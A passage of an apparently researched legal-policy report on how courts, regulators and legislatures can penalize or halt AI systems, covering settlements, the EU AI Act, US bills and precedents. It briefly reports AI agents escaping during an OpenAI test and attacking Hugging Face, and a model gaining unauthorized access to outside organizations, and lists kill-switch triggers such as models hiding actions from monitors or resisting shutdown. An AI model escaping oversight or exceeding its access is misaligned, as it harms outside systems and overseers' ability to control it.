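This is good evidence that the case, or the publicity around it, sped up the announcement, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would not have built the controls otherwise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had also written to OpenAI about children's safety that September, and the FTC had included the company in the chatbot inquiry. Meta announced parental controls for its own AI characters in October, two months after Reuters exposed its internal rules on how chatbots could talk to children, so bad publicity can apparently produce a similar change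 without such a lawsuit.

OpenAI has kept adding such features. In May 2026 it introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be in serious danger. Rinkerman links the feature partly to concern about self-harm, but no court or settlement required it.

By October, Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the Raine case, had worked with other lawyers to file a dozen complaints against OpenAI, many of which are now proceeding together in the California courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group and its co-counsel filed four more on October 14. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Combining cases makes it harder for OpenAI to wear down families one at a time, which brings the amount it can expect to pay closer to the harm plaintiffs could prove.

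### $1.5 billion for pirated books

Anthropic made the best-known payment by an AI company. Three authors sued it in 2024 over books used to train its Claude models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was lawful but downloading millions of them from pirate websites was not. Anthropic agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and rejected arguments that the amount was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

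The settlement covers more than 482,000 books and pays about $3,000 for each. Authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). American copyright law normally allows damages between $750 and $150,000 per work, and the top figure applies only to deliberate infringement. At trial, Anthropic could therefore have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion for these books. Even a small chance of owing an amount near the top of that range gave the company a strong reason to settle for $1.5 billion.

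Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from the pirate libraries and any copies it had made of them, unless another legal duty required it to keep them. It did not have to destroy or retrain any model, and the authors had little basis for demanding that because Alsup had found the training lawful. The settlement released Anthropic only from past claims and did not cover claims that Claude's output copies a book.

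Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was a heavy penalty compared with the price of the books it pirated. If a legal copy of each book cost $20, the company paid about 150 times what it would have spent buying them. But it had raised $13 billion from investors days before it announced the settlement, so it could pay and keep operating.

Anthropic began its most important change in how it got books months before authors sued it. According to Alsup's ruling, the company had become less keen on training with pirated copies "for legal reasons". In early 2024, it hired a former Google executive to obtain books lawfully, and it went on to buy and scan millions of printed ones. Fear of lawsuits can therefore change a company's conduct before anyone sues. But Anthropic kept the pirated files, so this fear did not stop all of its unlawful conduct.

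### What the attorneys general got from OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained some of the strongest commitments from OpenAI without suing it. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and state attorneys general make sure that charities use their assets properly. OpenAI wanted to turn its business arm into a more conventional company, which it could not safely do if either official objected. SoftBank, an investor, could cut its promised funding by billions of dollars if the change didn't happen by the end of 2025, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree quickly.

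The two officials announced on October 28, 2025 that they would not oppose the plan. In exchange, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The nonprofit keeps control of the company, including the power to appoint and remove its directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model.
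- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to how it is governed.

OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control. When it abandoned that plan in May 2025, it credited discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. This is better evidence of cause than the timing of a new feature, because the company itself named the officials who influenced it.

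OpenAI had already said in 2024 that the safety committee could delay a model's release, so the conditions mostly turned a voluntary policy into a commitment to the states. The committee consists of OpenAI's own directors, and the attorneys general can't order it to halt a release. The agreement therefore helps mainly if the committee wants to stop a model and the rest of the company doesn't.

Musk tried to get much more through the courts and has so far got nothing. He said OpenAI's leaders had taken the $38 million he donated to a charity and used it to build a for-profit business. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The jury did not decide whether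 OpenAI had betrayed its mission, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

Musk lost because he sued after a three-year deadline. California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, and doesn't need to be a donor. Public officials are therefore much better placed than a former donor to enforce OpenAI's charitable promises, if they choose to.

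### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

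A subpoena gives the FTC something like discovery before any lawsuit exists. It is not an accusation, and the agency may end the investigation without taking action. If the FTC finds a violation, it can seek a consent order, and its orders often last 20 years. Such an order could control a company's safety claims and security practices for many generations of models.

Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. This shows that the company considers such changes possible, but not that it expects them. Companies selling shares have good reason to disclose every serious risk, because investors may sue over any they leave out.

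### Altered products or a cost of business?

Meta's settlement over social media shows that a lawsuit can both cost a company money and change its products. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay 29 states $17.1 billion, according to Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal*. That is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, and Meta could treat the payment alone as a cost of business. But NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported that Meta also agreed to sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook. The lawsuit clearly led to those changes, because Meta accepted them as terms of the settlement.

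OpenAI could easily reach a similar settlement. The eight states' complaints repeat many of the claims against Meta, including that the company misled parents and collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI could afford a large payment along with age checks and limits on emotionally manipulative features, and those changes would help some of its users.

The view that lawsuits are just a cost of business is much more convincing for the models themselves. None of these cases has made a company withdraw a model or delay a new one. OpenAI did pause its training in 2026, but only after its own agents had escaped. Fear of liability may also have played a part. If the state lawsuits reach discovery, OpenAI may have to hand over the messages its executives exchanged when they decided to stop, which could reveal whether liability was a factor.

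## What can legislatures require of systems already on the market?

A legislature can restrict AI systems without meeting the tests that a plaintiff faces in court. Under *Winter*, a plaintiff who puts the chance of disaster at 5% will struggle to get an injunction, but a statute could let an agency halt a model at that level of risk, or ban a type of product outright. Legislatures have rarely gone that far with AI. Most of their AI laws require companies to disclose or report information, and the European Union is the main exception.

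### How a new law reaches an old product

A legislature can exempt existing AI systems from new rules, as governments usually exempt older cars when they tighten safety standards, or it can give the systems' makers time to adapt. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, gives most existing systems twelve months to comply and those in healthcare, education and finance eighteen. Perez notes that the authorities can suspend a system during that time if they find it risks serious harm.

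A legislature can also set conditions on continuing to sell a system. OpenAI provides ChatGPT anew every day, so selling it is an ongoing act that a new law can regulate. A statute that forbids offering a chatbot without age checks after January 1 covers chatbots launched years earlier, without punishing companies for anything they did before that date. Legislatures therefore have much more control over old hosted models than over old cars, which the carmaker sells only once. An open-weight model is more like a car, since its maker has no control over copies already downloaded.

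The strongest tools are prohibitions and recall powers. A prohibition is predictable, but the legislature has to know in advance what to forbid. A recall power lets an agency deal with dangers nobody foresaw, but the legislature has to trust the agency's judgment.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses all of these methods. It now treats existing systems as follows:

| Rule | Applies from | Systems already on the market |
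|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | February 2, 2025 | No exemption |
| Ban on "nudification" and child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | No exemption |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Models released before that date have until August 2, 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | Systems released before that date had until December 2, 2026 |
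| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education | December 2, 2027 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |

The original prohibitions cover practices such as social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that sold such systems had to stop by February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

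### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. That July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to the dates in the table. The stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

This delay will permanently exempt some systems. Suppose a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants in November 2027. If the company never significantly changes the design, the high-risk duties will never apply to the software. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the amendment clarifies that a system qualifies for the exemption if at least one unit was on the market in time. A company can therefore avoid the duties by releasing a product early. However, AI companies change their products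 constantly, so many will probably lose the exemption within a few years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The same amendment added the ban on nudification, which took effect on December 2, 2026. It forbids companies to sell systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It also covers a general image generator if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can easily and repeatedly get such material from it. Reasonable safeguards might include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and blocking certain requests.

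The maker of a general image generator can therefore obey the ban without withdrawing the model. Grok could stay on the market if its filters worked well enough. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 the European Commission had to use the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to open an investigation into X over Grok's images. The new ban lets regulators address the AI system directly. The AI Act doesn't regulate personal, non-professional use, so the ban does little about a private individual who runs an open-weight model at home, and ordinary criminal law has to deal with that person.

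### Can the EU recall a general-purpose model?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It enforces them through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the office's powers in three steps. The office can demand documents from a company. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the company to obey the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

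The Act calls this last step a "request", but a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold talks with the company. If the company offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, an arrangement much like a consent order.

For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. A company that earned more than that from the model in Europe might choose to pay and carry on. The 2026 amendment makes this less attractive. It gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also built the underlying model. If a company disobeys an order about such a system, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the same company, that is about €2.7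 million a day, or about €1 billion over a year.

The AI Office does not appear to have used its recall power. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. The office then questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On November 24, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

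Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that the Act may not cover these incidents. The Act excludes research and testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The Commission can answer that its guidelines make companies responsible for a model's risks from the start of its main training run. That answer is fairly strong if the company later releases the model in Europe, but weak otherwise. In any case, the recall power applies only to models on the market, so it wouldn't give Florida the development halt the state wants.

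The European Commission also seems unlikely to order a recall soon. It describes informal technical talks with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". Christoph says that the team overseeing the riskiest models is small, and that one recent report recommended a staff of at least 160 by 2030. A small team can send questionnaires, but would find it much harder to defend the recall of a leading model against OpenAI's lawyers.

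The EU AI Act gives companies until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into line with its duties for general-purpose AI. The law firm WSGR advises companies to check which of their models this later deadline covers. The deadline matters little for the most capable models, since OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cutoff, but it does cover older open-weight models that people still use, such as DeepSeek's R1.

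### Seven laws out of forty

Perez's survey of forty sets of rules shows how unusual the EU is. The rules included statutes, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. The seven he counted as binding require someone to stop a system or service, give an official the power to order a stop, or require a built-in way to stop it.

| Law | Who can or must stop something | When |
|---|---|---|
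| EU AI Act | Makers must build a way to stop high-risk systems; businesses must suspend their use; authorities can order withdrawal or recall | Mainly when a system presents a risk or breaks the rules |
| South Korea's informatization act | The head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea's AI act | The science minister can order a company to cease a violation | After an investigation finds a breach |
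| Vietnam's AI law | Makers must fix, suspend or recall a system; authorities can order suspension or recall | After a serious incident |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Companies must stop illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | On discovery of the content; after a refusal to correct, or in serious cases |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots | Companies must limit or stop the service; regulators can order it to stop | On discovery of a major security threat; after a refusal to correct, or in serious cases |
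| California's AI Transparency Act | The maker must revoke a customer's license within 96 hours | When the customer has disabled the label that marks AI-generated content |

The law is weaker than even this list suggests. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it runs, and only the EU's applies to the general-purpose model on which a system is built. The EU's best-known provision, which requires a "stop" button on high-risk systems, is among those that the amendment delayed until December 2027. A national authority that finds a risky system can give its maker up to 15 working days to act, which is reasonable for hiring software but much too long when an agent is attacking a computer network.

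Companies also control much of the evidence. The EU Act requires a business to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. But the maker writes the instructions, and the business usually can't inspect the model. The older Korean law avoids this problem by letting officials act on imminent danger from any source, but it gives that power to so many agencies that Perez doubts it would work in a real emergency.

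### What the states require

Under California's law, the only American one among the seven, a customer loses its license over a missing label, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The state's better-known AI safety law, SB 53, includes no power to stop a system. It took effect in January 2026 and applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train frontier models. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model, and they must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

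New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Both laws count it as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But Perez points out that neither law specifies how officials should respond to such a report or lets them halt the model.

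SB 53 can restrain a company indirectly by penalizing it for breaking its own published plan. For example, OpenAI's safety framework commits it to halt further development if a model reaches the "critical" level of danger before suitable safeguards are specified. If OpenAI published that commitment under SB 53 and then ignored it, California could sue. However, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run, and a company can revise its plan.

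Both states considered stronger laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, including training runs and any copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul, left out that ban.

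State legislatures have been quicker to regulate companion chatbots. Perez counts thirteen such laws in twelve states. They make companies disclose that the user is talking to a machine and refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires the chatbot to end the conversation. A California bill that did not become law would have made the chatbot pause after a second sign of crisis within 72 hours, until an employee or agent of the company had reviewed the exchange.

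### What Congress and the president have done

President Trump's Executive Order 14,409 of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities dangerous enough to make them "covered frontier models", according to the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In September, the president and six companies also signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", Perez notes, and it does not mention halting a system.

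The most direct proposal in Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, and it has not become law. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of compute to develop. They would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take proportionate action after any of these incidents:

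- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company that disobeyed the order could owe up to $20 million a day. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is more than a third of its daily revenue and about seven times the EU's daily maximum. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could appeal to a federal court.

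The bill's definitions need work. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill. But the bill might not cover that attack, because it excludes incidents during "structured testing", a gap similar to the one in the EU's Act. The government could argue that the test ended when OpenAI's agents escaped. The fourth trigger, by contrast, is so broad that it might cover a shopping assistant that started recommending the wrong brand. The bill requires the order to be proportionate, which should prevent a shutdown over something so trivial, but a court would have to enforce that requirement.

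Other bills would pause or delay AI more broadly. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing program. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress adopted safeguards. The moratorium would slow the training of future models but leave today's models in service. A narrower California bill proposed a four-year moratorium on toys with built-in chatbots, which are much easier to ban.

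Congress has also considered pre-empting state regulation of AI, which means displacing state law with federal law. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't pre-empt state law by itself, and in October 2026 Perez still listed the California and New York laws as enacted.

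If Congress pre-empted state AI laws without replacing them, California could not try again to pass a bill like SB 1047. Florida's lawsuit might survive, since pre-emption bills often spare general laws such as those on consumer protection and negligence. States would then be in the odd position of being able to ask a judge to stop an AI company under old laws, but unable to pass a new law specifying when a stop is justified.

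### What the Constitution would allow

If Congress or a state banned companies from offering a certain kind of model starting next year, the companies would have only a weak argument that the law was retroactive. The Constitution bans retroactive criminal punishment, and a rule about what companies may offer next year doesn't punish anyone for past conduct. The argument would be much stronger if a legislature tried to fine OpenAI for having trained a model before the law existed.

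Companies could also demand compensation, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even for people who had owned theirs before the ban. The government owed them nothing, partly because they could keep the feathers or give them away. Similarly, a company barred from selling access to a model would still have the weights. It would have a better claim if the government seized the weights for itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay farmers when it takes their raisins. A law requiring a company to destroy its weights would fall somewhere in between, although governments can often destroy dangerous property without paying.

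Free speech is the most serious objection, but its strength depends on why the legislature acted. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, where it had 170 million users. The Court accepted that Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data, a concern unrelated to what people said on the app. That reasoning would help defend a law against models that can hack into computers, but a law against chatbots that express certain ideas would be much harder to defend. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because it restricted speech based on its content.

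The limit on burdening interstate commerce applies only to states, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate that commerce. The Supreme Court's decision in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross suggests that a state can ban the sale of a dangerous model to its own residents, but a court could still strike down the ban if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits.

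Congress also can't pass a law that punishes a named company without a trial. TikTok argued that the law targeting it did this, but a federal appeals court disagreed because the law was meant to prevent future harm. Still, a statute that covered every company with a dangerous model would be safer from this kind of challenge than one that named OpenAI.

### Should anyone have the power to stop a model?

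The June directive against Anthropic, with its doubtful legal basis and no right to a hearing, is a good argument for a specific statute. Without one, the next administration that fears a model will probably stretch some other law. Leaving the decision to companies isn't a good alternative. They know the most about their models, but they lose money by withdrawing them. Perez contrasts AI with aviation, where airlines have their own engineers and independent investigators examine accidents. Most businesses that use AI have to rely on what its maker tells them.

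Opponents worry first about mistaken shutdowns. Suppose that shutting down a leading model costs its users and maker $200 million a day, and officials fear that the model could help someone carry out an attack causing $60 billion in damage. A three-day shutdown costs $600 million, so it is worthwhile if it removes a 1% chance of the attack. A thirty-day shutdown costs $6 billion, so it would have to remove a 10% chance. Fairly weak evidence can therefore justify a short shutdown, but officials should need much better evidence to extend it.

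The harm from a shutdown also depends on what people use the model for. Losing a writing assistant for three days is annoying, but a hospital or power company might depend on the same model. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and the Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to consider this when writing the rules. A criminal who could fake a government order could also use the shutdown mechanism to switch off a service that millions of people rely on.

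Political abuse is the hardest problem. An administration could cite a vague danger to punish a company that had criticized it, and many people suspected something like this in June. Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons, identify the activity to be stopped, set conditions for restarting it, and expire after a short time unless officials show again that the order is necessary. The company would also get a prompt review. These limits would help with mistakes as well as abuse. The Kill Switch Act provides for review but sets no expiry date or conditions for restarting.

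Such limits would be far better than what Anthropic got, but only if officials had to follow them. Congress would also need to stop the Commerce Department from using export rules to shut down models for everyone. Otherwise, an administration that wanted to avoid the new law could send another letter like the one in June.

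## What happens after an order to stop is issued?

A company that loses in court usually appeals, and it may also look for something profitable that the order doesn't forbid. Meanwhile, somebody has to check whether the company is obeying and decide when it may start again. Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments he examined fully explains when a halted system may resume, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

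### Apple's 27% commission

Epic Games, maker of the video game Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over the rules of the iPhone's App Store. Apple kept 30% of what users paid for digital goods inside apps and forbade developers to steer customers elsewhere to pay. In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over Musk's case against OpenAI, ordered Apple to stop prohibiting buttons, links and other "calls to action" that direct customers to other ways of paying.

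Apple appealed, and the order did not take effect until January 2024, 28 months after the judge issued it. Apple then allowed links but charged a 27% commission on purchases that customers made through them. The appeals court's opinion, attached to Apple's later petition to the Supreme Court (Apple, 2026), explains why developers had no reason to use the links. On a $10 purchase, Apple took $3 inside the app or $2.70 through a link. A developer who used a link also had to pay someone else to process the payment, and Apple knew this would cost more than the 30 cents saved. Apple also showed customers a warning screen before they left the app, after discussing how to make it "scarier".

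Epic had to do most of the policing. It returned to court two months after Apple's plan took effect. The judge held nine days of hearings and made Apple hand over internal documents. On April 30, 2025, she held the company in contempt, barred it from charging any commission on these purchases, and referred Apple and one of its officers for criminal investigation.

The appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but reversed the permanent ban on commissions. Judges use civil contempt to make a party obey or to compensate the other side, so the party must be able to end a coercive sanction by complying. The court suggested that the judge could have banned commissions until Apple proposed a reasonable one. By the same logic, a federal judge could halt an AI company's training until it obeyed an order, but could not use civil contempt to ban training permanently as punishment.

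On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when its text does not mention the conduct (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Apple's main argument is that the original order never mentioned commissions. The court's docket lists oral argument for January 11, 2027 (*Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026).

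Gonzalez Rogers refused to pause the case during the Supreme Court's review, saying that a pause would only serve Apple's "propensity for delay" (MLex's *Apple loses bid to stay app store litigation during Supreme Court review* (2026)). Two days later, Apple proposed commissions of 5% to 15% on US linked-out app purchases (MLex's *Apple proposes 5% to 15% commissions on US linked-out app purchases* (2026)). By then, Apple had collected nothing on these purchases for nearly a year under the order and said it was losing billions of dollars (The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over the App Store contempt finding*).

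AI companies would have many ways to use the same tactic. Suppose a judge forbids OpenAI to train any new model with more than a stated amount of compute. The company could train several models just below the limit and combine them, or keep improving an old model in small steps. If Apple wins, neither would be contempt in federal court unless the order clearly covered it. Apple's argument is reasonable, since injunctions are supposed to be specific. A judge could reduce the problem by defining a training run broadly, requiring notice of smaller runs, and appointing an expert to inspect the company's computing records. Florida's state courts have their own contempt rules, which also generally require a clear order.

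Delay is a bigger problem for AI than it was for the App Store. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT 21 months later. If a judge had ordered OpenAI to withdraw the model on the day it came out, and appeals had taken as long as Apple's, OpenAI would have retired it before the order took effect. A plaintiff's best protection is to persuade the courts not to suspend the order during the appeal.

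### The second drilling moratorium

Governments find ways around court orders too. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar responded in May with a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the industry, sued to overturn it.

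Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium on June 22, mainly because the government had not justified it. His *Order and Reasons* (2010) recounts that Salazar's report said experts had peer-reviewed its recommendations, but the draft they had seen covered only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. The final moratorium covered new wells deeper than 500 feet, and several of the experts publicly disagreed with it.

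Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued another on July 12, with a longer explanation and much the same effect. Feldman held the Interior Department in contempt, writing that each step it took after his injunction "showcases its defiance" (JURIST's *Federal judge finds US government in contempt for drilling moratorium* (2011)). Courthouse News reported that he also awarded Hornbeck $530,000 in fees and costs.

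A divided appeals court reversed Feldman's contempt ruling in 2012. It agreed that the second moratorium essentially reinstated the first, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2012), but Feldman had barred the department only from enforcing the first. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) quotes the court's conclusion that the department had not violated "the clear terms of the injunction as drafted". Hornbeck asked the Supreme Court to decide essentially the same question that Apple has now raised, but the Court declined in December 2013, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell*.

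Hornbeck's victory in June 2010 therefore did little to restart drilling. The government lifted the second moratorium that October, but took until the end of February 2011 to approve the first deepwater well of the kind it had halted.

Fewer jobs were lost during the drilling halt than the size of the industry suggested. Feldman's order cites an estimate of 150,000 jobs directly related to offshore operations. A federal interagency report in September 2010 estimated that the Gulf Coast had temporarily lost 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, partly because drilling companies kept many of their workers. The halt was still a serious blow to the people who lost their jobs. But the gap between the two figures suggests that counting everyone who works in an industry, or uses its products, is a poor way to estimate the harm from a temporary stop.

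*Hornbeck* also shows what Anthropic could have gained by challenging the June directive. If a judge had struck down Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter because it gave too little explanation, Lutnick could have sent another with a fuller explanation the next day. A ruling that export law doesn't cover remote use of a model would have protected the company much better, because a fuller explanation can't give him a power that Congress never granted.

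### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

The 737 MAX had a flight-control system called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash. That winter it estimated that without a fix the design might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA finally grounded it on March 13, 2019, after China and the European Union had done so. Officials with a clear legal power to stop a dangerous product may therefore not use it in time.

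Once the FAA had acted, it required much more than a promise from Boeing:

- Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once in response to a high reading.
- FAA pilots tested the new software in flight, and crews from four countries and regions evaluated the training.
- The FAA published the proposed changes and took public comments.
- Airlines had to install the software, move some wiring, retrain their pilots and fly each stored plane without passengers before using it again.

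The FAA lifted its order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. European regulators followed in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the plane until January 2023. Boeing estimated its direct costs at about $20 billion.

This is a good but limited precedent for halting an AI system. A regulator could require a company to reproduce the failure, show that its fix works, let outsiders try to defeat it, and return the system to a few users first. The staged return of Fable 5 included some of these steps. But nobody can yet identify the part of a large model that makes it deceive people or break into computers, the way Boeing's engineers could identify the software that had pushed the planes down.

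Even in aviation, fixing one fault doesn't prove the whole product is safe. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts, and the FAA grounded 171 planes.

For most AI models, a suspension as long as Boeing's would amount to permanent withdrawal, even if the regulator intended it to be temporary. The 737 MAX was still a valuable plane after its 20-month grounding, but GPT-4o lasted only 21 months in ChatGPT.

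### Can an order reach the whole world?

Courts have disagreed about how far an order to an internet company should extend. Equustek, a Canadian maker of industrial equipment, accused a distributor of using its trade secrets to make a competing product. The distributor ignored court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling online. Google removed 345 of the distributor's web pages from search results on google.ca, but the distributor moved its products to new pages. A judge then ordered Google to remove the distributor's websites from its results everywhere, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 2017.

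Google persuaded a federal judge in California that the Canadian order was unenforceable in the United States. A British Columbia judge later refused to lift the order, because the American ruling did not forbid Google to comply with it. A company that does business in both countries can therefore face contempt in one for disobeying an order that is unenforceable in the other.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a narrower approach in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). The French privacy regulator wanted Google to remove certain results about people from every version of its search engine. The court held that EU law required Google to remove the results only from the versions for EU countries and to discourage Europeans from finding them another way. National authorities could still order worldwide removal in a suitable case.

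The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Canadian judges doubted that Google would offend any country's values by helping to stop the sale of products based on stolen secrets, while the European case concerned a right to have personal information removed, which many countries don't recognize. An order against an AI agent that breaks into computers would resemble the one in *Equustek*, since hacking is a crime almost everywhere. An order about what a chatbot may say about politics would be much harder to justify outside the country that issued it.

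A company can block access to a hosted model in one country by checking users' internet addresses and payment details. Some people will get around the block, as programmers in Italy seem to have done in 2023, but most businesses won't risk it. Blocking access doesn't stop a training run, however. If a court in Munich wanted to halt training in Texas, it would have to threaten OpenAI's European business or ask an American court for help, and the American court could refuse.

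### Could OpenAI simply leave?

OpenAI could copy its model weights to another country within hours, but moving the rest of the business would take years. It would need huge numbers of advanced chips, whose export the United States restricts, and enough electricity for a large city. It would also have to persuade its researchers to move and find a government willing to accept the risks that led to the order.

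OpenAI wouldn't escape an existing American injunction by moving its headquarters abroad. A federal injunction binds the company, its officers and employees, and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey. A judge could still fine the company, seize its property in the United States and penalize executives who remained there. OpenAI would probably have to give up its American customers to escape entirely.

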